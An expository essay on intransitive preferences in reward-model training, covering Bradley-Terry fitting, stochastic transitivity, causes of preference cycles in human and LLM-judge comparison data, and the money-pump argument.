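# Criteria for judging intransitive preferences in reward models

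## Comparisons, reward models and intransitivity

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use the scores to train the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

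An annotator, or a pool of annotators, may prefer response A to response B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and much of decision theory treats them as a sign that something is wrong with whoever holds them. With a reward model, it is harder to say what is wrong, or with what. The annotators may have made a mistake or meant every choice, and the model may have reproduced the cycle or removed it. Any judgement therefore requires a standard and an object to apply it to, and the choice of object depends on how comparisons become a reward.

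### From a comparison to a policy

Developers use comparisons mostly when a prompt has no single correct answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that two models wrote for the same prompt. An annotator would struggle to rate either poem on a scale that other annotators share, but can still say which is better.

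Lambert describes two scales on which annotators compare responses. One has five points with a tie in the middle, and the other, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, has eight points and no tie, which forces the annotator to lean one way. He reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response before training, so "much better" and "barely better" become the same label. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write each comparison as a triplet of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The triplet doesn't record who chose, so one annotator contradicting herself looks the same as two annotators disagreeing.

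The usual way to turn triplets into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It is older than computing: Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. The model gives each response a reward r, and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

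P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The difference in rewards equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. Adding ten to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

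In a language-model setting, r is itself a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all triplets of this loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the chosen response leads by 1, the comparison costs 0.31. If it trails by 1, the cost is 1.31.

The reward then becomes a training signal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure as three stages: training on good demonstrations, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy, the language model being trained. In the last stage, the policy π receives reward for its responses and is penalised for moving away from the reference π_ref, the model it started as. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution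 is from another. The best policy has a closed form, in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). When β is small, small differences in reward therefore largely determine which responses the policy gives.

### Kinds of transitivity

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Otherwise they are intransitive. The strict violation of transitivity is a preference cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The classic example of a milder violation involves sugar.

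*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes an example of intransitive indifference from *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956). A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube of sugar, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, so cup 400 is at least as good as cup 399, cup 399 is at least as good as cup 398, and so on down to cup 0. If "at least as good as" were transitive, cup 400, with five cubes, would be at least as good as cup 0, but the person prefers cup 0.

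Luce showed that a class of intransitive indifference is substantially equivalent to an ordinary utility theory with a just noticeable difference added. Suzuki gives the version that Scott and Suppes later proved for finite sets of options, in which the agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ for a fixed threshold δ. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ, so strict preference remains transitive and cannot form a cycle.

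A Bradley-Terry model can fit the coffee example. Suppose drinkers choose cup 0 over cup 400 in 99% of comparisons, and the reward falls evenly along the row. The log-odds of 4.6 are then spread over 400 steps, so drinkers choose each cup over the next 50.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take well over 100,000 comparisons of a single pair. Indifferent annotators have to guess if the form has no tie option, so their data would look much the same.

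Real comparison data consist of rates, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Transitivity therefore needs a version for rates. Weak stochastic transitivity is the modest one: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, points out that this is just ordinary transitivity, applied to the relation "wins at least half the time". Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more, namely that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. Say A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Weak transitivity then requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and strong transitivity at least 80%. (A moderate version, which asks for the smaller of the two rates, would settle for 70%.)

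The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong condition. The model is even stricter than that condition, because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. Hamilton and colleagues present the model as a consequence of the rule that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B and 7 to 3 that B beats C, then they are 28 to 3 that A beats C, so A must beat C 90.3% of the time.

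### The running cycle

Suppose that, among three responses to one prompt, A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. This invented example is the running cycle. It violates weak transitivity, the most lenient of the conditions, which requires A to beat C in at least half of comparisons, because A beats C in only 40%.

Suppose annotators compare each pair of responses 100 times. A wins 80 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 120. B wins 20 times against A and 70 times against C, and C wins 60 times against A and 30 times against B, so each has 90 wins. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero shows that each response's predicted number of wins must equal its observed number. B and C therefore receive equal rewards. A receives a higher reward because the model always ranks responses by number of wins when every pair is compared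 equally often, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats as familiar. The model must predict 120 wins for A against two equally strong opponents, or 60 against each, and a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

| Comparison | Rate in the data | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% |
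| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

The Bradley-Terry fit underestimates each win rate around the cycle by 20 percentage points. This reverses the majority between A and C. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but in the data C beats A 60% of the time, so the model does worse on this pair than if it had predicted 50%. Over all three pairs, predicting 50% for every comparison gives an average loss of 0.693, and a model free to match each rate would reach 0.595. The Bradley-Terry fit reaches 0.680, about a seventh of the possible improvement over predicting 50%.

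Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If the true rates form a cycle, the closest model is still not very close, and more data would not fix this.

The fitted rewards also don't show whether the preferences were intransitive. Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing one verdict on each pair in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) leaves every win total unchanged, and Bradley-Terry uses only those totals when the number of comparisons is fixed. Reversing 20 of the 100 verdicts on each pair this way makes A beat B 60% of the time, B and C split evenly, and A beat C 60% of the time. These preferences are transitive and match the fitted model exactly. Both datasets produce the same rewards, so nobody who sees only the rewards can tell which one the annotators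 supplied.

When raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking also depends on how much weight each pair gets in the data, and any of the three responses can come first if one pair is left out. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and ranks the responses A, B, C. If the missing pair is B and C, the ranking is C, A, B, and if it is A and B, the ranking is B, C, A.

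With the balanced fit, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the optimal policy produces A 96.6% of the time, even though annotators prefer C to A in six out of ten comparisons.

Labels in a dataset can form a circle even when the underlying preferences are transitive. If one verdict per pair is drawn from the fitted model's transitive rates, the three verdicts form a circle 24% of the time, 12% in each direction. The two directions are equally likely because of a defining property of Bradley-Terry, which Hamilton and colleagues list as the product rule. In the running example of a cycle, the two directions have probabilities of 33.6% and 2.4%, and this is the kind of imbalance to look for. Detecting it requires repeated comparisons of the same three responses, and a dataset with only one pair per prompt has no triples to check.

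Small samples can also hide intransitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, observes that the usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show that the rates are transitive. Toyoda's test instead takes a violation as the null hypothesis, which only sufficiently strong data can reject.

### Where a fault could lie

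A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. If r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C), even if annotators preferred C to A. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, count this as a defect because it prevents the model from capturing preferences that are cyclic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same limitation because it also gives each response a single number. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and uses an implicit reward that it computes from the policy's own probabilities.

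So the complaint that a reward model has intransitive preferences is, for the most common kind of reward model, false. The question of fault has to fall on something else, and there are four candidates:

- One annotator's preferences. The same person, over repeated comparisons, may favour A over B, B over C and C over A.
- The pooled preferences of many annotators. A pool can have a cycle even if no member does.
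- A pairwise preference model or a model judge. A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first wins. A model judge is a language model that compares or scores responses, and its verdicts serve as evaluation or as training reward. When either one compares responses directly, without first giving each a number, it can contain a cycle.
- The behaviour of a policy trained on any of these.

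The last item is needed even for a policy trained on a scalar reward. A scalar reward ranks responses to the same prompt without cycles, but its rankings for different prompts don't have to be consistent with each other. Suppose three separate prompts ask which is better, A or B, B or C, and C or A. A scalar reward model can give its highest reward to the answer "A" on the first, "B" on the second and "C" on the third. Its ranking is transitive within each prompt, but a policy that maximises the reward chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

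Intransitivity in any of these places can be judged a fault by three standards. On the exploitation standard, intransitive preferences are faulty if someone could exploit whoever has them, typically with a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. On the representation standard, they are faulty if they can't be represented by a utility function, which assigns one number to each option. On the reporting standard, a model's preferences are faulty if they differ from the preferences its developers built it to report. The Bradley-Terry fit to the cycle in the running example meets the representation standard because it is a utility function, but it fails the reporting standard because it reverses the majority preference between A and C.

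## What produces cycles in comparison data

A cycle in comparison data can come from random error, from a criterion that changes from pair to pair, from pooling people who disagree, or from one person whose settled preferences are cyclic. The cause matters most for the reporting standard. If the cycle comes from annotators' errors, a reward model reports their preferences more accurately by ignoring it. If they meant every choice, or if the cycle accurately reflects disagreement in the pool, a model that removes it misreports their preferences. A cycle of three verdicts looks the same whatever its cause, but the causes differ in how often they can produce cycles and in what happens when the same people compare the same pairs again.

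### Random error

Suppose a judge compares three responses whose true ranking is A, B, C, and gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. The judge arrives at A over B, B over C and C over A by judging A–B and B–C correctly and A–C wrongly, which has probability e(1 − e)². The opposite cycle takes two mistakes and one correct verdict, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is:

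e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Error rates of 10% and 90% therefore both produce a cycle 9% of the time, because a judge that is nearly always wrong reverses the correct ranking very consistently. A low cycle rate is evidence that a judge is consistent, but not that it is right.

The cycle rate peaks at 25%, when the judge chooses between each pair at random. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives the same ceiling for people who apply a transitive ranking with random errors. The ceiling applies when the judge gets A and C, the pair furthest apart in the ranking, wrong no more often than the neighbouring pairs.

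Error can also favour one direction. If the error rate e is 10% on every pair, the cycle that needs one mistake occurs in 8.1% of cases and the cycle that needs two occurs in 0.9%. Bradley-Terry makes both directions equally likely only because it implies fewer mistakes on A against C. If the odds are 9 to 1 on each neighbouring pair, they are 81 to 1 on A against C, an error rate of 1.2%. A higher rate of cycles in one direction is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry, but ordinary error can cause it. In the running example, the evidence against ordinary error is the total rate of cycles in both directions. One verdict per pair produces a cycle 36% of the time, well above the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

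Errors also cancel out over repeated comparisons. As long as e is below 50%, the majority verdict on each pair ends up correct, and correct verdicts cannot form a cycle. The majorities in the running example do form a cycle, so error could explain them only if annotators got at least one pair wrong 60% of the time, even under the most favourable true ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) consider even error rates approaching 50% an unsatisfying explanation of people's choices.

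### A criterion that changes from pair to pair

Suppose an annotator compares three answers to a question about a drug's side effects, judging each pair by its most obvious difference. She picks A over B because A is noticeably more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is shorter. Her choices form a cycle, even though accuracy, clarity and length each rank the three answers transitively and she applied each one correctly. She will repeat the cycle whenever the same differences stand out to her.

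A person's ranking can also change from one occasion to the next, regardless of which pair is offered. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who meets his advisor three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three places on campus. She chooses the alumni centre over the business library in 20 of 30 meetings, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her choices over the term violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive on every day.

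The annotator can follow all three steps of her cycle 100% of the time, but the advisor cannot, because she uses one ranking each day and any ranking agrees with at most two of the steps. Over many days, the advisor's rates for the three steps therefore add up to at most 2. Her rates are two thirds each, so they reach this bound. Regenwetter and colleagues use the bound, in the form of the triangle inequalities, to test for intransitivity.

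### Pooling people who disagree

Pooling comparisons from several annotators can produce a cycle even when each annotator's preferences are transitive. The classic case is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. One voter ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

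Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, carry this over to language models. Their preference model predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. In an appendix they give three people who score three responses as follows:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
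| Response 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person ranks the responses by the scores in their column, so each ranking is transitive. Persons 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, persons 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. These majority preferences form a cycle, and a randomly chosen person agrees with any given step of it with probability 2/3. Although nobody made a mistake, a preference model must reproduce the cycle to describe this pool correctly.

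The cycle appears because comparisons record only which response each person prefers. All three responses have an average score of 5, so a developer who could collect the scores and trusted them to mean the same thing for everyone would see a three-way tie.

If everyone in the pool is transitive, the rates around a cycle add up to at most 2, the same limit as when the advisor's location changes. The rates in the running cycle are 80%, 70% and 60%, which add up to 2.1, so transitive people cannot produce them, however much they disagree. Someone with a cyclic preference contributes 3 to the total instead of at most 2, so at least a tenth of the pool would have to have one. Random error cannot raise a transitive pool's total above 2, because it pulls every rate towards 50%.

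This conclusion requires a lot of data. With only 100 comparisons of each pair, a pool whose true rates add up to exactly 2 would show a total of 2.1 or more about one time in ten. The same pool must also judge every pair. If doctors compared A with B and the general public compared the other pairs, the change of judges could push the total above 2. The equivalent in a reward model would be a criterion that changes from pair to pair.

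Munos and colleagues use the same nine numbers to show that pooling over responses can also cause a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and never makes a mistake. One policy produces responses 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine comparisons. A leaderboard of language models can therefore contain a cycle even when the judge's verdicts on individual responses do not.

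### Individuals with settled intransitive preferences

A single person can also have cyclic preferences while using one criterion and making no errors. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who will reward whichever broker's portfolio earns more over the year. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B pays $3 million for certain. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A earns more than B with probability 2/3, B earns more than C with probability 2/3, and C earns more than A with probability 5/9. Someone who wants the likelier winner of each pair therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has no reason to change any of these choices on reflection. The mathematics dates to work by Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła in 1959.

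The dispute over whether real people have such preferences is much older than reward modelling. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In a version that Regenwetter and colleagues converted to 2007 dollars, the gambles run from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by one chance in 24 and $1.40. A person who disregards small differences in probability will choose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair, but may choose the better odds between the first gamble and the last, which creates a cycle.

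Tversky screened 18 volunteers and ran the experiment with eight who seemed prone to intransitivity. Each person compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between to keep them from remembering their answers. They had to choose one gamble every time, and Tversky counted the one they chose more often as preferred. Some of these preferences formed cycles, and he concluded that an individual's preferences can be intransitive.

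Regenwetter and colleagues object that this is a majority vote among one person's choices, and a majority vote can cycle even when every voter is transitive. They propose a mixture model, in which a person always has a transitive ranking, but the ranking can change. The probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The rankings can have any probabilities, and the model allows no extra error. With up to five options and forced choices, the model fits if and only if, for every ordering of three options x, y and z, the rates of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to at most 2.

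Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded that limit on at least one cycle, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). The number of violations was a poor guide to their statistical significance. One participant exceeded six of the 20 limits (p = 0.34), while another exceeded only one but had a lower p-value (p = 0.20). In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that nonetheless cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

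They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, one had cash gambles with equal expected values, and one had prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Across the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, they found two significant violations, both by the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three. Their test was reasonably sensitive, since it caught 76.6% of violations in a simulation. They also checked 107 older data sets that pooled choices across participants, and found that 12 exceeded the model's limits, four of them significantly.

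But the mixture model can also fit people who are intransitive. Two people with opposite cycles, pooled together, choose each option in a pair half the time, which is well within the limits. Regenwetter and colleagues have shown that transitive preferences can explain nearly all of the data, but they accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain it too.

Butler and Pogrebna suspected that earlier researchers had used the wrong gambles. They designed ten sets of three lotteries, using the portfolio example as a rough guide, and added an eleventh set of a more familiar kind as a control. Each lottery had three equally likely payoffs. One hundred students at the University of Warwick compared every pair twice, with a ranking task and an unrelated task in between, and played one randomly chosen question for real money. Cycles made up 6% of choice patterns in the control set.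 In the other ten sets they made up 18% to 59%, and 26.5% overall.

The overall cycle rate of 26.5% is only slightly above the 25% that random choices would produce. But the students were more consistent than chance, making the same choice both times in 68.1% of comparisons. If error was the only reason they changed their minds, an error rate of e would make the two rounds disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the expected cycle rate. The observed disagreement of 31.9% therefore predicts cycles in 16% of cases, well below the observed rate.

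Repeated cycles are stronger evidence of intransitive preferences. In the 1,000 combinations of student and lottery set, students repeated all three choices 366 times, and 117 of the repeated patterns were cycles. Random errors at a rate of about 20%, which fits the disagreement between students' repeated choices, would produce around 17 repeated cycles. Transitive rankings that shift between choices can produce more. In the extreme case, every choice comes from a fresh draw among Condorcet's three rankings, and the favoured cycle appears 8/27 of the time, or 29.6%. Butler and Pogrebna give that as the ceiling, although the opposite cycle adds another 1/27. About 89 of the 1,000 combinations would then repeat a cycle. The students repeated more cycles than this, but some may have remembered their earlier answers.

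A large part of the excess comes from one set of lotteries. X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. The students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time, and X over Z 73% of the time. These rates add up to 2.09, almost the same as in the running cycle. About 60% of choice patterns in this set were cycles, which neither random error nor shifting rankings can explain. Of the 31 students who repeated their pattern exactly, 26 repeated a cycle. Without this set, 91 of 335 repeated patterns were cycles. That is far more than random error would produce, but not much more than the maximum of about 80 that shifting rankings could produce.

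The effect is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. When Butler and Pogrebna raised X's lowest payoff from £3 to £5, cut Z's lowest from £5 to £3, and raised Z's highest from £27 to £30, cycles fell from 119 of 200 patterns to 42. Most cycles across the ten sets ran in the opposite direction to what the fund manager's rule predicts, so the students were following some other rule.

In the ranking task, which showed X, Y and Z together, 48.5% of students' rankings put Y first, but students had chosen Y over Z in only 35.5% of direct comparisons. Anyone with a fixed ranking who puts Y first must also prefer Y to Z. The third option apparently changed what the students paid attention to, which looks more like a criterion that changes with the options on offer than a settled preference. Repeating the comparisons is not enough to tell these apart, because a person may repeat a cycle and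 then withdraw it on seeing all three options side by side.

Work on alignment does not need to settle whether individuals have intransitive preferences, since pooling preferences across people is enough to produce cycles. Munos and colleagues leave the question open and point out that average preferences can be intransitive either way. The results from the lottery with the £27 prize are hard to explain as only noise or disagreement between people, so it would be a mistake to claim that individuals cannot have cyclic preferences. However, two researchers designed that lottery to provoke cycles, so it does not show how often annotators have cyclic preferences when they compare texts.

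### What human preference datasets can show

Many preference datasets cannot be used to test whether annotators' preferences contain cycles, because they have only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. Even three or more responses are not always enough. If annotators rank all the responses together and developers then split the ranking into pairs, the pairs are transitive because they come from a single ranking.

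To find a cycle, annotators have to compare all three pairs separately. To find its cause, the dataset has to record who made each comparison, and the same people have to repeat some of them:

| Cause | Most cycles possible with one verdict per pair | Largest total of the rates around a cycle | What repeated comparisons show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 25% | 2 | The majority verdicts form a ranking |
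| Pooled transitive people | 33%, with a new person for each verdict | 2 | Each person keeps to their own ranking |
| Criterion that changes with the pair | 100% | 3 | One person repeats the cycle, but may withdraw it on seeing all three choices |
| Settled intransitive preferences | 100% | 3 | One person repeats the cycle and stands by it |

The Moral Machine, an online experiment from outside reward modelling in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit, gives some idea of how divided a human pool can be. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of rankings to its human comparisons and found three. The largest, with 59% of the weight, places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives instead, and the third,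 with 15%, resembles neither.

This disagreement is serious, but it would not necessarily produce a majority cycle. If more than half of a pool shares one ranking and follows it without error, that group decides every comparison, so the majority preferences are transitive. Condorcet's example produces a cycle because no more than a third of the voters share any one ranking.

### Model judges

Model judges are much easier to test than people because a researcher can have them compare every pair in both orders, as many times as needed. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) runs such comparisons with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to a fixed baseline model's. This ranking makes sense only if the judge is roughly transitive, because otherwise a different baseline could give a different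 order.

Xu and colleagues took sets of three models, with large or small differences in quality between them, and had a judge compare their responses to each instruction. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity:

| Quality gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
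|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

The GPT-4-Turbo judge was intransitive about twice as often when all three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. For the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge, the difference in quality had almost no effect. OpenAI has since replaced both judge models, and Xu and colleagues tested no other judges.

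If the violations were all cycles caused by random error, the e(1 − e) formula would put the error rate at about 4% to 9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 30% to 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither figure is implausible, so the violation rates alone do not show that the judges had a settled cyclic preference.

Much of the error came from position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions when the two responses swapped places. Averaging the two orders leaves a preference close to 50%, so small, arbitrary differences determine which side of 50% it falls on. That would explain why its rate of cycles is so close to the 25% expected from choosing at random.

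GPT-4-Turbo also violated transitivity on some instructions where the order of responses did not affect its choices. Xu and colleagues attribute these violations to the judge's own reasoning, and suggest that it compares responses of similar quality by criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors. They may be right, but a judge that got a few close pairs wrong in both orders would produce the same violations.

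Presenting each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random, but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity, and letting it declare ties increased both.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all instructions, but they did find milder departures from Bradley-Terry. GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50% of comparisons against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size can change leaderboard rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which of the 20 served as the baseline.

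### Language models' own preferences

Chawla and colleagues tested more directly whether a single noisy ranking could produce a model's choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, whom the Moral Machine's car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and in both orders.

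Chawla and colleagues set out to reject the hypothesis that every item has a fixed score, and that a model adds independent noise to the two scores and picks the higher. Bradley-Terry is one version of this hypothesis. All versions imply strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far the data fall short of it. They ordered the items by average win rate and checked every triple i, j, k in that order. If i beats j 80% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time, i should beat k at least 80% of the time. If i beats k only 75% of the time, the shortfall is 5 points. They then compared the average shortfall with simulations from the best single ranking, without assuming that the link between scores and choices is logistic.

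The shortfall was too large for a single ranking to explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. It remained significant in all of them when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt wording and the order fixed. Some of the violations were cycles, although a shortfall can occur without one, as the 75% example shows. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

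Chawla and colleagues think the models contain several transitive rankings, much as a divided group of people does. Their mixture model draws one of up to five rankings for each comparison and sometimes replaces the choice with a coin toss. On pairs not used for fitting, it usually predicted choices at least as well as single-ranking models. The rankings often disagree about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, near New York, and the main ranking puts it 41st. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple.

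A mixture of rankings cannot explain all of the intransitivity. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including three of the four tasks for Google's Gemma 4 31B, the fit converged on a single ranking, yet the earlier test had found intransitivity in those combinations too. Chawla and colleagues mention noise that is correlated across comparisons as a possibility they did not separate out. Adding up the rates around each cycle would be a useful further check, since no mixture of transitive rankings can bring the total above 2.

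These results fit poorly with the well-known claim in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) that language models have coherent preferences, which a utility function can represent, and that these preferences become more coherent as models grow. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the claim by gradually improving one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version, A+, to B. A model that prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, has a cycle.

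Ajayi and colleagues took statements from the earlier study and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the statement improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, and a version of GLM-4.5 without post-training did worst, at 10.1%. Yet the models could usually identify the better of two versions of the same statement when they compared them directly, choosing it 97.3% of the time on average.

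Larger models did not reliably pass more often. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher pass rate than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways. The largest increase was in GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

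A curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, even from 90% to 85%, but a cycle requires the win rate to drop from above 50% to below it, so these figures are not cycle rates. The untrained GLM-4.5 failed nine curves in ten, although a steadily rising curve fitted its win rates almost perfectly. A completely flat curve, however, passes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations but also the fewest curves with a significant trend, so some of its passes may come from statements that it always or never chose, however good they were. The test does show that a utility function can fit a model's choices well overall and still get many improvements wrong.

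Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to how the options are framed, so that the criterion changes from pair to pair. They observe that win rates were mostly close to 0% or 100%. This pattern is compatible with the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. At that setting, a model that favours each step of a cycle with probability 2/3, as Condorcet's voters do, would choose in a cycle on almost every trial.

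## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

The exploitation standard rests on the money-pump argument, and the oldest example of a money pump is a job offer. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955 and credited Norman Dalkey with the idea. In Gustafsson's (2022) version, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case she gets a better title for only a little less money. She also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

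### Three trades and foresight

Suppose she already holds A. The dean offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A at a charge of $20. Let A⁻ be A minus the $20 charge, and suppose she still prefers A⁻ to B. If she judges each offer on its own, she accepts all three. She has then paid $20 to get back the contract she started with, and the dean can repeat the offers.

A money pump proves little if the offers take the agent by surprise, because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. But as Frederic Schick objected in 1986, an agent who knows the offers can also see where they lead. She can use backward induction, predicting her last choice and using that prediction to make the choice before it.

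At the third offer she would take A⁻ over B, so accepting the second offer gets her A⁻, and refusing it leaves her with C. She prefers C to A, and presumably to A⁻ as well, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C, and refusing it leaves her with A. She accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C and all her money.

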